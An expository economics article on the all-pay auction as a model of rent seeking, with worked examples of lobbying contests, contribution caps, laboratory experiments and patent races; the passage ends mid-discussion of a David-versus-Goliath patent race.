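# The all-pay auction as a model of arms races and competitive R&D

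## How the all-pay auction works and what it predicts

An all-pay auction is a contest in which every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. People rarely hold such auctions, but economists use them to model rivalries in which the contenders commit money or effort they cannot get back, such as firms lobbying for a licence, laboratories racing for a patent, states arming against each other and, since 2018, companies racing to build advanced AI. They use the model mainly to estimate how much the rivals will spend in total, compared with what the prize is worth.

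Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of lobbying. A rent is a gain beyond what is needed to get someone to undertake an activity, such as the extra profit from a monopoly licence. Firms that spend money to win the licence use up some of that gain, which economists call rent dissipation. They measure it as expected total spending divided by the value of the prize. Dissipation is full when expected spending equals the prize's value. Economists call it under-dissipation when spending is lower and over-dissipation when it is higher.

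The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to these losses in 1967. Later writers usually assumed full dissipation, reasoning that competition among many rent seekers would leave none of them a profit. But often only a few well-connected firms compete. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, modeled lobbying as an all-pay auction and found that two contenders are enough for full dissipation.

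### The rules, and why no fixed bid is safe

*The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1990) illustrates the game with a dollar bill. Each of n people puts some money in an envelope. The seller keeps all the money and gives the dollar to whoever put in the most. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the losers would get their envelopes back.

The basic version assumes that bidders choose their bids at the same time, so nobody can react to a rival's bid, and that everyone knows what the prize is worth to everyone else. Bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain or loss, and there is no minimum bid. If the prize is worth V to each of them, a bidder who bids x gains V − x by winning and loses x otherwise. Tied bidders share the prize or draw lots for it.

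An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder can do better by changing only its own strategy. Hillman and Samet show in three steps that the auction has no equilibrium in which every bidder bids a fixed amount.

1. A positive bid below the highest one loses for certain, so its owner would do better to bid zero. Any positive bids must therefore be equal.
2. Equal positive bids do not last either. If only one bidder has bid a positive amount, it can shave its bid and still win. If two or more have tied, any of them can add a penny and take the whole prize.
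3. If everybody bids zero, a penny wins.

A bidder can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing its bid at random from a set distribution so that rivals cannot predict the bid and narrowly exceed it. In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing its distribution, given the distributions the others use.

### Equal bidders

Let F(x) be the probability that a bidder bids x or less, and suppose all n bidders use the same F. Someone who bids x beats the other n − 1 with probability F(x)^(n−1), and so expects to gain

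F(x)^(n−1) × V − x.

A bidder will randomise only among bids that do equally well, so this expression must take the same value at every bid in use. To find that value, look at the bottom of the range. No single amount can carry a lump of probability, because a rival could go a hair above it and get a jump in its chance of winning for almost no cost. Bids therefore spread out smoothly. They also start at zero, since a lowest bid above zero would lose for certain and still cost something. A bid of zero never wins and costs nothing, so it gains nothing, and every other bid in use must gain nothing too. Setting the expression to zero gives Hillman and Samet's solution:

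F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V.

The average bid under this distribution is V/n, so the n bidders together spend V on average, however many there are. The same total can be found without the integral. Someone always wins the prize, so the bidders' combined gain is V minus their total spending. Each bidder's expected gain is zero, so their expected total spending must be V.

If the prize is worth 100 and there are two bidders, F(x) is x/100, so each draws its bid uniformly from 0 to 100. A bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so the bidder receives 30 on average and pays 30. Each bidder spends 50 on average, for an average total of 100. With four bidders, F(x) becomes (x/100)^(1/3), and small bids are much more common. Half of bids fall below 12.5 and about a fifth fall below 1, though another fifth exceed 50. Each bidder now spends 25 on average, so the average total is still 100.

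These figures are averages. In a single auction for a prize of 100, two bidders may together spend anything from nothing to 200, and half the time they spend more than 100. Rivals who spend 160 between them have therefore not necessarily made a mistake. In equilibrium, however, their total spending cannot exceed the value of the prize on average, because a bidder who expected to lose money would bid zero instead.

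Hillman and Samet noticed that the bidders need not all behave alike. Some may stay out, and the expected total of the bids is still V as long as at least two remain. They thought these were the only equilibria besides the symmetric one. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that when three or more bidders share the highest valuation, there is also a continuum of equilibria between these two types.

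One of their examples, restated for a prize of 100, has three bidders. The third bidder stays at zero half the time and otherwise bids above 25. The other two bid more heavily below 25, just enough to make that range unprofitable for the third. Average bids are about 35, 35 and 29. Varying the threshold from 0 to 100 produces the whole family of equilibria. In all of them, expected total spending is 100 and every bidder expects to gain nothing. Under equal valuations, the model therefore determines expected total spending but only loosely constrains how it is divided among the bidders. The equilibrium is unique only when the two highest valuations exceed all the others.

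The result also holds in some related games. In a war of attrition, costs mount until one side quits, so the winner spends only as much as the last rival to quit. Hillman and Samet note that dissipation is also full in this game when the contenders value the prize equally and know that they do. Unlike a bidder in an all-pay auction, however, a contender in a war of attrition may end up spending more than the prize is worth.

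*Search Contests* (2026) derives full dissipation from a model without random bids. Rivals pay a fixed cost for each random draw and decide when to stop. With four rivals, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, each rival makes 25 draws on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the value of the prize.

### Unequal bidders

Full dissipation depends heavily on the bidders being equal. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) studied bidders who value the prize differently. For example, the highest valuation, v1, might be 100 and the next highest, v2, might be 60.

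The weaker bidder will never bid more than 60. The stronger one can therefore bid 60 (or a hair above), win for certain and keep 40, so it must expect to gain at least 40 in any equilibrium. It cannot expect more, since the weaker bidder would then have room to outbid it at a profit. The weaker bidder expects to gain nothing. These two facts fix both distributions, because each bidder's randomising has to keep the *other* one indifferent:

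- The stronger bidder wins with a bid of x whenever the weaker bids less. For its gain to be 40 at every x, the weaker must bid x or less with probability (40 + x)/100. At x = 0 this is 0.4, so the weaker bidder bids zero 40% of the time. Otherwise it draws evenly from 0 to 60.
- For the weaker bidder's gain to be zero at every x, the stronger must bid x or less with probability x/60. It draws evenly from 0 to 60 and never sits out.

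The stronger bidder spends 30 on average. The weaker bidder bids 60% of the time and averages 30 when it does, so its overall average is 18. It wins half of the contests it enters, or 30% of all contests, so its expected profit is 0.3 × 60 − 18 = 0. The stronger bidder wins the other 70% and has an expected profit of 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40.

Total spending is 48, which is 80% of what the prize is worth to the weaker bidder and less than half of what it is worth to the stronger. The general formula, which Baye and colleagues set out in their 1990 working paper, is

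expected total spending = v2(v1 + v2)/(2v1).

Raising the favourite's valuation, v1, lowers expected total spending. When both bidders value the prize at 60, they spend 60 in total. If one bidder's valuation rises to 100, the total falls to 48, and at 200 it falls to 39. The favourite does not bid more as v1 rises, because its bid distribution depends only on the weaker bidder's valuation, v2, but the weaker bidder gives up more often.

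A third contender with a valuation of 50 would stay out entirely. A bid of x beats the favourite with probability x/60, so its expected return is at most 50x/60, which is less than x. Hillman and Riley suggest that this explains why so few parties take an active part in many political contests, and why they spend so little relative to what is at stake.

Differences in ability work the same way as differences in valuation, as Baye and colleagues point out. Suppose two firms would each earn 100 from winning, but the second has to spend 100 to accomplish what the first does with 60. If bids are read as effort, the bidding is the same as in the 100-and-60 example. Total spending is different, because the second firm's 18 units of effort cost it 30, so the two firms spend 60 in all. Anyone applying the model to real budgets has to keep track of whether they are counting effort or money.

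The 1996 paper also covers one strong bidder facing several equal weaker ones, a common picture of an incumbent and its challengers. There is again a continuum of equilibria, but these differ in expected total spending. In the paper's example, the valuations are 2, 1 and 1. In every equilibrium the favourite's expected payoff is 1, each challenger's is zero, and both challengers bid zero at once half of the time. In the most lopsided equilibrium one challenger never bids, and expected total spending is 3/4. If the challengers use the same strategy, each bids zero about 71% of the time, the favourite bids slightly less on average, and expected total spending falls to about 0.72.

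The gap is small, but surprisingly, spending is lower when more challengers are active. The working paper by the same authors acknowledges that it is unclear how rational players should choose among so many equilibria, let alone how real players do.

### What else lowers total spending

More generally, expected total spending equals the average value of the prize to whoever wins it, minus the gains the bidders expect to keep. In the 100-and-60 example, the winner values the prize at 88 on average and the favourite expects to keep 40, so expected total spending is 48. Anything that sometimes leaves the prize unawarded, or lets bidders keep a gain, will therefore reduce dissipation.

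A minimum bid can leave the prize unawarded, because Hillman and Samet assume that nobody gets it if nobody bids. Suppose two bidders compete for a prize worth 100 and the smallest allowed bid is 20. Each stays out with probability 0.2, so both stay out 4% of the time, and expected total spending is 96. This equals the expected value of the prize awarded, so dissipation is still full in that narrower sense. As the number of bidders grows, the shortfall from 100 rises toward the minimum bid, so expected spending falls toward 80.

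Hillman and Samet prove that risk-averse bidders spend less than V in total, however many of them there are. A higher bid makes winning more likely, but it also increases the loss if the bid fails. For example, if two bidders compete for a prize worth 100, each would accept a sure 38 in place of a coin-flip for 100, and their attitude to risk does not change with their wealth, Hillman and Samet's formula gives total spending of about 84.

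When valuations are private, bidders no longer need to randomise. Suppose each of two bidders knows its own valuation but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bid then depends on a valuation the rival cannot see, so the rival cannot predict it.

Let b(v) be the bid of a bidder with valuation v. If that bidder bids as though its valuation were w, it beats a rival whose valuation is below w, which happens with probability w, so its expected payoff is vw − b(w). Bidding b(v) is its best choice only if the slope of b at v equals v, which gives b(v) = v²/2. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 therefore bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.32.

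The average bid is 1/6, so the two bidders spend 1/3 in total. The winner's valuation averages 2/3, so half of the prize's expected value is left over. Each bidder benefits because the rival doesn't know their valuation. With n bidders, the same reasoning gives a dissipation rate of (n − 1)/n, so dissipation is still nearly complete when there are many bidders.

Under these assumptions, the all-pay auction raises the same revenue on average as an auction in which only the winner pays. Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Open vs. Sealed*, confirm this equivalence in simulations of five auction formats, provided that bidders' valuations are independent.

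*An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) solves the two-bidder game for any independent valuations, including known ones. It extends the lesson of the 100-and-60 example by showing that, starting from two identical bidders, weakening one always lowers expected total spending. Strengthening one can raise or lower it, because higher valuations support higher bids but inequality discourages them.

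*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in contests fought over several rounds also has an upper limit below the value of the prize. The limit depends on the smallest number of battles that can decide the contest, and it approaches the full value of the prize as that number grows.

That leaves luck. In an all-pay auction the highest bid wins for certain, which is a strong thing to assume about a patent office or a legislature. The usual alternative is the lottery contest, or Tullock contest, in which spending more improves the odds without guaranteeing anything. With two contenders spending x and y, the first wins with probability

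x^R / (x^R + y^R).

The exponent R measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. At R = 1, a contender's chance equals its share of total spending. Fixed bids are stable here, because outspending a rival by a penny raises the chance of winning only slightly. Each of n equal contenders spends (n − 1)V/n², the point where another unit of money adds exactly one unit of expected prize, so total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize. For a prize of 100, two contenders spend 25 each and four spend 18.75 each, for totals of 50 and 75, whereas the all-pay auction gives a total of 100 in both cases.

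The two models converge as R rises. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) start from the known result that each of two equal contenders spends VR/4 as long as R is no more than 2. At R = 2, their total spending reaches V. Above 2, the formula no longer describes an equilibrium, because the contenders would together spend more than the prize is worth (150% of it at R = 3), and each would expect to lose money and would rather bid zero. For years the formula was mistaken for a theory of over-dissipation. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries show that contenders randomise instead, and that if they can bid any amount, their total spending on average exactly equals the value of the prize.

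They checked this against a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, which offered pairs of subjects a prize of eight dollars. At R = 1 the subjects spent a total of 56% of the prize's value, against a prediction of 50%. At R = 3 they spent 84%, far below the uncorrected prediction of 150% but fairly close to the corrected one of 97.5% to 100%. The authors suspect that risk aversion explains the remaining gap. The test was loose, because the subjects could add to their spending over a short interval instead of bidding once.

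The all-pay auction is the limit of this family as R goes to infinity, but contests with a much smaller R can behave like it. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found an equilibrium with complete dissipation across a wide class of contest rules, but left open whether the same contests had other equilibria with different total spending. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, showed that when luck plays a small enough part, every equilibrium yields the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay auction. For two equal contenders, full dissipation begins at R = 2, where someone who spends 50% more than a rival wins about 69% of the time.

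## Lobbying for a political favour

The lobbying version of the model grew out of an argument about whether the value of a monopoly or a tariff measures the resources that people waste trying to get it. A monopoly causes a loss even if nobody lobbies for it. Its high price drives away customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make, and economists call the lost value the deadweight loss. Tullock counted the spending to win the monopoly profit as a further loss, even though the profit itself looks like a transfer from customers to the firm.

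According to *Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008), Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner assumed full dissipation in their early studies, so they measured the waste by the profit itself. If a monopoly earns its owner 60 and causes a deadweight loss of 40, its cost to society by this method is 100.

A licence usually lasts for years, and the amount firms spend lobbying for it depends on how long the winner expects to keep it. Suppose a licence earns 10 a year, and money due next year is worth 90% as much as money today, so that holding the licence forever is worth 100. If the winner is sure to keep it, the firms spend 100 at the outset. If there is instead a 50% chance each year that the government will hold a new contest, the firms spend only about 18 on each contest. But the contests recur, and Aidt and Hillman show that the present value of all the spending is still 100. Abolishing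 the licence after the first contest would therefore save about 82 in lobbying if the firms had expected new contests, but nothing if the winner was sure to keep it, because the firms would already have spent the full 100.

All of this assumes full dissipation. Hillman and Riley replied that contenders with unequal stakes spend much less, because the weaker of the top two often bids nothing and all others stay out. If a tariff is worth 100 to one industry and 10 to its strongest opponent, the opponent bids nothing 90% of the time and the two together spend 5.5 on average. Using the tariff's value of 100 as an estimate of lobbying spending would overstate it by a factor of about 18.

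### A firm against its customers

A monopoly creates unequal stakes by itself, because customers lose more from it than the firm gains. Baye and colleagues (1996) analyse this with a game that Wenders (1987) and Ellingsen (1991) had studied. Two or more firms lobby for the sole right to run a public utility, and a consumer organisation lobbies against them. The regulator sides with whoever makes the greatest effort. If a firm wins, it earns the monopoly profit, T. If the consumers win, the regulator sets the price at the cost of supplying one more unit. The consumers then keep T and avoid the deadweight loss, H.

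With T = 60 and H = 40, winning is worth 100 to the consumers and 60 to a firm. These are the valuations from the earlier example, so if one firm lobbies, on average the consumers spend 30 and the firm spends 18, and the firm wins 30% of the time. The expected deadweight loss is 30% of 40, or 12. Adding the 48 spent on lobbying gives a total waste of 60, which equals T.

With a low price and no lobbying, consumers would be 100 better off than under the monopoly. In equilibrium they expect to gain only 40 and the firms expect to gain nothing, so 60 is wasted. Baye and colleagues prove that the waste equals T for any number of lobbying firms, provided that all the lobbying is waste.

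So the profit measures the total waste in this game, including the deadweight loss, which the early method would count a second time. That method is correct if consumers stay out, because two firms then spend 60 between them, one of them is certain to get the monopoly, and the total loss is 100. Consumers may well stay out, since each gains little from a lower price and can leave the lobbying to others.

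Some lobbying money, such as a bribe, is a transfer to the politician, whereas the hours that lawyers spend on a hopeless application benefit nobody. The table gives the expected loss to society when all, half or none of the spending is waste.

| Who lobbies | Spending | Deadweight loss | Loss if all spending is waste | If half is | If none is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers and one firm | 48 | 12 | 60 | 36 | 12 |
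| Consumers and two firms | 46.4 | 13.6 | 60 | 36.8 | 13.6 |
| Two firms, no consumers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 40 |

In the middle row, the two firms use the same strategy. The consumers bid a little less than they would against one firm and lose more often, so the deadweight loss is higher. Society therefore does better when only one firm lobbies against the consumers, unless all the lobbying is waste. A regulator who keeps the lobbying money also does better with only one firm.

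### Barring the keenest bidder

A politician who wants as much money as possible may also choose who gets to compete. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) start from the law against openly selling political favours. Refunding the losers' contributions would reveal that the favour was for sale, so the politician keeps every contribution, which makes the sale an all-pay auction.

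Suppose three lobbyists value a favour at 100, 50 and 48. If all three can compete, the third stays out, the second often gives up, and expected spending is 37.5. If the politician bars the first, the other two compete hard because they value the favour almost equally. Expected spending rises to about 47, although the favour now goes to someone who values it only about half as much as the excluded lobbyist. Baye and colleagues use this exclusion principle to explain why politicians so often announce a shortlist of finalists, which need not include the best candidate. Barring the top lobbyist raises expected spending only if the remaining contenders' values are close. In this example, the third lobbyist must value the favour at more than about 41.

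Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object that the result depends on the politician having to reward the highest bidder. Suppose the politician instead announces that the keenest lobbyist can win only by bidding almost 50 more than anyone else. That lobbyist then adds nearly 50 to every bid, the others bid as before, and expected revenue is about 87.5. Under this rule, barring the keenest lobbyist never raises expected revenue. The politician must know the top two valuations to set the margin, but choosing whom to bar also requires knowing the valuations.

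The principle also did badly in the laboratory. In *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, Fehr and Schmid (2017) had 144 students in Berlin play 50 rounds in groups of three. The prize was worth 16 and 15 points to the two weaker bidders and either 30 or 51 to the strongest. The computer barred the strongest bidder in about half of the rounds. In theory, this should have raised total spending from 12.3 to 14.5 points when the strongest bidder valued the prize at 30, and from 10.5 to 14.5 when they valued it at 51. Instead, average spending fell from 17.8 to 16.9 in the first case and from 18.3 to 14.5 in the second, though only the second fall was statistically significant.

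The strongest bidders caused the failure. In most rounds they bid 16 or more, which no sensible rival would top, although in theory they should have spread their bids evenly between 0 and 16. Bidding this high felt safe but reduced their earnings. Those with a valuation of 30 earned 11.0 points on average when they did it and 14.9 when they bid less. When Fehr and Schmid replaced the strongest bidders' actual bids with the theoretical ones, they found that barring these bidders would have raised revenue. But a politician has no reason to exclude the strongest lobbyists if they bid as cautiously as the bidders in the experiment.

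### Caps on contributions

Many countries limit what a lobbyist may give to a politician. Che and Gale (1998) showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that such a limit can increase total spending. For example, two lobbyists who value a favour at 100 and 60 spend an average of 48 in total without a limit. If neither may give more than 28, the favourite, who values the favour at 100, can no longer shut out its rival by giving 60. If both give 28, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. The weaker lobbyist then expects to gain 2, which is half of 60, less the 28 it gives, and the favourite expects to gain 22. Either would lose by giving less, so both give 28 and the total is 56.

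The outcome depends on where the cap lies:

- Between 30 and 60, it changes the pattern of bids but leaves average total spending at 48.
- Between 24 and 30, it raises the total above 48, to almost 60 at the upper end.
- Below 24, it lowers the total. A cap of 20 cuts it to 40.

A cap below 30 also means that the favourite wins half the time instead of 70%, so the average value of the prize to the winner falls from 88 to 80. If all the spending is waste, the two lobbyists' combined net gain is 40 with no cap, 24 with a cap of 28, and 40 again with a cap of 20. In this example, only a cap below 20 raises this gain. Che and Gale add that helping the weaker side to win more often may benefit society if that side is a scattered group, such as consumers, whose lobbying understates what they have at stake.

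Low caps can also attract new contenders. A third lobbyist who values the prize at 50, for example, would stay out if there were no cap. Under a cap of 16.5, giving the maximum buys a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth about 16.7 to this lobbyist, slightly more than the contribution. All three lobbyists give 16.5, for a total of 49.5.

Che and Gale observed that real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after the United States introduced limits on contributions. They did not treat this as proof that the limits raised spending, because much else had changed and donors could get around the limits.

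Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) questioned whether real caps bind so strictly, citing the $3.2 million fine that Ehud Barak's party in Israel had to pay in 1999 for exceeding campaign finance limits. They assumed that a lobbyist can exceed the cap at a cost that rises gradually with the excess. Each lobbyist then in effect chooses a total outlay, including expected fines. Because both face the same schedule of fines, the one with the larger outlay still gives more and wins. The contest over outlays is therefore the original all-pay auction, and the average total outlay stays at 48 whatever the cap.

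In their 2006 reply, Che and Gale accepted this argument but showed that the cap matters again if it hurts the stronger lobbyist more than the weaker one. For instance, the stronger lobbyist may be better at raising money, while the weaker one relies more on volunteers or persuasion. A cap on money then binds the stronger lobbyist first, narrows its lead and raises the total cost of the contest. The threat of prison can have a similar effect if the stronger lobbyist also has lower costs.

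In the United States, the usual penalty for exceeding a cap on political contributions is a fine. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, count 600 cases from 2003 to 2008, with fines totalling $18.6 million, or about $31,000 each. They show that even a cap enforced by fines affects the outcome if the politician already favours one side. The other side must give more to overcome that preference, so it reaches the cap first. Tightening such a cap can raise total contributions, but any binding cap makes it less likely that money changes the politician's decision. *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, also by Pastine and Pastine, finds that if nobody can exceed the cap, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions.

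A government seldom knows the lobbyists' valuations when it writes the law, so it can't target the right range. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* concludes that a lower cap always reduces expected spending when judged in advance, though it may raise spending in a particular contest. In other theoretical work, Fang (2002) found that caps do not raise total spending in lottery contests, and Szech (2015) found that the increase disappears if the favourite wins all ties.

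Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested bid caps with 240 participants in Bonn. Pairs with valuations of 180 and 60 played 40 rounds, some with a cap of 29 and others with a limit of 200, which was too high to matter. In theory, the cap should have raised total spending from 40 to 58. In the later rounds, total spending averaged 45.4 with the cap and 45.7 without it. The cap raised the weaker players' average bid from 12.4 to 20.2 but lowered the stronger players' from 33.3 to 25.2. The weaker players still bid nothing about a fifth of the time under the cap. The prediction required both players to bid the full 29, so any deviation left the total below 58.

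### How much lobbyists spend

Tullock had concluded by 1972 that lobbyists, at least in the United States, spent about an order of magnitude less than the value of the benefits they sought, according to *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016).

That figure is a rough impression. Hillman and Ursprung explain that governments that benefit from handing out favours have little reason to collect data on how people compete for them. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a population or of upscale restaurants and golf courses in capital cities. These signs suggest that people seek favours, but they can't show what share of a favour's value lobbyists spend. Broader estimates depend on what counts as rent seeking. Cowling and Mueller, for instance, obtained high figures for the United States and Britain in 1978 by including private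 firms' advertising.

Unequal stakes alone could explain a gap of that size in some cases. In the two-bidder model, total spending falls to a tenth of the favourite's valuation when the other bidder values the prize at about 17% as much. A difference that large is plausible when an industry seeks a tariff and its opponents are scattered, but much less so when two similar firms want the same licence.

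Tullock preferred other explanations. Voters punish politicians for obvious handouts, so politicians hide them, and hiding them is expensive. In his example, a city that wants to favour its bus drivers subsidises routes that few people use, which increases the demand for drivers, instead of just raising their pay. Suppose this costs the public 100 and benefits the drivers by 30. People will compete for 30 rather than 100, so they spend less on lobbying, but the city has wasted the other 70 on little-used routes. On this account, the losses can be large even when spending on lobbying is low.

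He also pointed to free-riding within interest groups. A tariff protects every firm in an industry, including those that paid nothing for the lobbying, so each firm prefers to let the others pay. *The social cost of contestable benefits* likewise argues that losses are lower in rich democracies because groups there usually seek collective benefits. In the auction model, a group bids as though its valuation were lower than its members' combined stake. Hillman and Ursprung think that both of Tullock's explanations apply less well to autocracies and weak democracies, where rulers have less to fear from voters.

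All these explanations predict low spending, so the low figures cannot show which one is right. Voting records provide another test, because in a pure all-pay auction the larger contribution always wins. Pastine and Pastine cite a 2003 survey by Ansolabehere and colleagues, which found strong evidence that contributions affect votes in Congress on labour issues but weak evidence on trade. All but one of the 36 studies that considered a politician's party or ideology found that it mattered. Pastine and Pastine's version of the model is consistent with these findings, because if the politician leans towards one side, the other side can give more and still lose. The link between money and votes may therefore look weak even where money changes some decisions.

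### Overbidding in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the main difficulty with the field evidence because the experimenter knows exactly what the prize is worth to each player. The clearest support for full dissipation comes from evenly matched players. When Fehr and Schmid barred the strongest bidder, the remaining two spent 16% more than predicted in one version of the experiment and almost exactly the predicted amount in the other.

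Unequal players overspent more. When the strongest bidder took part, Fehr and Schmid's groups spent 45% more than predicted if that bidder valued the prize at 30, and 74% more if the value was 51. In Bonn, pairs with no effective cap spent 14% more than predicted. Davis and Reilly (1998) and Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) also found overbidding in earlier all-pay experiments. The strongest bidders overspent in both Davis and Reilly's and Fehr and Schmid's experiments.

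These results partly fit Hillman and Riley's explanation of why lobbyists spend so little. Total spending was well below the favourite's valuation, at about a quarter of it in Bonn and about a third in Berlin when the valuation was 51. But a stronger favourite should also have reduced total spending, and in Berlin it did not.

Players also bunched their bids at the two ends of the range, although the theory predicts an even spread. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues think that limited reasoning about rivals explains much of this. A strong player who expects a weaker rival to bid at random will bid just enough to win for certain. A weak player who expects that will bid nothing, and a strong player who expects the weak player to bid nothing may make only a tiny bid. Dislike of losses can't explain all the zero bids, because sometimes both players habitually bid nothing, when either could have gained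 by bidding slightly more.

Experience helped only partly. The predicted average spending was 40 both without an effective cap and with a mild cap of 53. In Bonn, average spending without an effective cap fell from about 48 in players' first ten rounds in each role to about 46 in their last ten. With the mild cap, it fell from about 65 to 53. Players also kept reacting to the previous round, although in theory each bid should be independent of the last. They had little to gain from correcting their mistakes. Given how the weaker players bid, a stronger player in the game without an effective cap could earn at most about 125 per round on average, and any bid from about 10 to 69 earned at least 110.

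## Patent races and military arms races

Firms in a patent race compete for a prize that does not exist until one of them invents it, unlike lobbyists, who compete for a favour that a politician can already grant. The firms' spending therefore affects when the prize appears as well as who gets it.

### The patent race as an auction

Dasgupta (1986), in *The Theory of Technological Competition*, modeled a patent race as an all-pay auction. Suppose each firm sets its research budget at the outset, a bigger budget always means an earlier discovery, and the first to make it gets a patent that shuts out the rest. The firm with the biggest budget then wins, and the others don't recover what they spent. If the firms value the patent equally, their combined spending equals its full value on average.

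The winner's budget also determines when the discovery is made, and a larger budget brings it sooner. With two equal firms and a patent worth 100, the winner spends 67 on average and the loser 33. With four equal firms, the average total is still 100, but the winner spends 57 and the losers spend 43 between them. In this model, extra rivals therefore delay the discovery and increase spending on duplicated work.

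Often one of the firms in a patent race already dominates the market. Baye and colleagues cite Dasgupta's work as an example of a race between an advantaged incumbent and several identical challengers. The incumbent usually has more at stake, because losing the patent means sharing a market it now has to itself. An incumbent that would earn 120 with the patent and 20 without it values winning at 100. A challenger that would earn 60 with the patent and nothing without it values winning at 60. These are the values in the earlier 100-and-60 example, so the incumbent wins a race between the two 70% of the time.

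### Luck, and rivals who can see each other

Amann and Leininger (1996) note that many models of patent races and arms races can be interpreted as all-pay auctions. But the models differ in how spending affects the chance of winning, so their predictions of total spending differ too.

In Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), discovery is partly a matter of luck. A larger laboratory has a better chance of success each month, but a smaller one may still succeed first. If doubling the budget doubles the monthly chance, and the firms care little whether they win this year or next, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. This is the lottery contest with R = 1, and Baye and Hoppe (2003) worked out the general conditions under which patent races and lottery contests are the same game. Total spending therefore stays below the value of the patent but rises with each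 extra firm, which brings the discovery forward. Loury likewise found that the discovery comes sooner on average as rivals join, even though each firm spends less.

When luck helps decide the winner, firms can expect a profit, which attracts more firms. With five firms and a patent worth 100, each expects to gain 4. If opening a laboratory costs 4, a fifth firm just breaks even by entering and a sixth would lose money. The five firms then spend 80 on research and 20 on opening their laboratories, for a total equal to the value of the patent. So even a race that depends heavily on luck can end in full dissipation if anyone may enter.

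Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985) considered firms that can watch each other's progress and change their plans. Suppose a patent is worth 100, each step towards it costs 5, and two firms take turns to make one step at a time. One firm needs four more steps and the other needs five. The leader will finish, since it can win 100 by spending another 20. The follower cannot catch up, so it quits at once, and the two firms together spend only 20 more. In an auction with sealed bids, the same two firms would spend almost the whole value of the patent, because neither would know it was behind.

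Fudenberg and colleagues showed that the follower has more reason to keep competing when it can overtake the leader, for example because the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. In Harris and Vickers's (1987) model, each step is uncertain. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together, so total spending depends on how long the race stays close.

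Economists have struggled to test which model is closest to real patent races because, as Thompson and Kuhn point out, the loser may leave no record. Their method of finding races misses those in which one firm drops out very early, the kind that the early step-by-step models predict. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), 16% of computing patents and 13% of communications patents come from races, but only 5% of biotechnology patents do. One explanation it offers is that biotechnology firms avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a field, because they fear paying for expensive medical trials and then not getting a patent. If so, the low figure for biotechnology partly reflects followers who quit early, as Harris and Vickers would expect.

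### Why spending on research is not all waste

A firm that loses a patent race may still have scientists it trained, equipment it built and knowledge it can use elsewhere, whereas a firm that loses a lobbying contest usually gets nothing for its money.

If the loser of a patent race can reuse some of its research, losing is less costly, so firms spend more. Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth 100 and the loser can reuse half of what it spent. In the auction model, their budgets total about 123 on average, and the loser recovers about 23 of that, so their net spending is still 100. A simple comparison of research budgets with the patent's value would show over-dissipation, meaning that the firms spend more than the prize is worth, although neither firm expects to lose money.

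Knowledge also spills over to rivals. If competitors can copy an invention despite the patent, the patent is worth less and firms have less reason to race for it. But a firm often needs its own research programme to be able to use what others discover, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Spillovers can therefore encourage research.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 to the winner but 250 to society as a whole, including the winner, because customers and later inventors also benefit. If two firms spend a total of 100 on the race, they expect no profit, but society gains 150. The firms have dissipated the whole private prize, yet much less than 100 is wasted. The waste includes any of the loser's work that nobody can reuse. It may also include some of the winner's spending, because a firm will pay a great deal to finish a day before its rival even if society gains almost nothing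 from having the invention a day sooner.

A government worried about duplicated research might consider limiting research budgets. Che and Gale remark that such limits could raise total spending and shorten the expected time to innovation. The cap of 28 in the 100-and-60 lobbying example does raise total spending. In Dasgupta's race, however, only the winner's budget determines the date of the invention, and the same cap lowers that budget from an average of 36 to 28. Without the cap, both firms spend less than 10 in about one race in twelve. If such small budgets would delay the invention by many years, the cap can still shorten the average wait, even though it also prevents the fastest races.

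### Patent races in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested both the sealed race and the step-by-step race. *David vs. Goliath* (Amaldoss and Jain, 2002) studies two firms competing for a patent, which is worth more to the firm with the stronger brand and better distribution. The paper predicts that the firm with less to gain will invest more and win more often. Subjects' overall behaviour was consistent with this prediction, and a model of gradual learning fit their decisions well.

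This prediction is the reverse of the one for the 100-and-60 auction, where the bidder with the higher valuation spends more and usually wins. For example, suppose the patent is worth 10 to Goliath and 5 to David, each can invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and nobody gets the patent if they tie. The budget limit prevents Goliath from shutting David out by investing slightly more than 5. In one equilibrium, David invests heavily enough to make Goliath willing to randomise. Otherwise, Goliath could make a profit by always investing 3.

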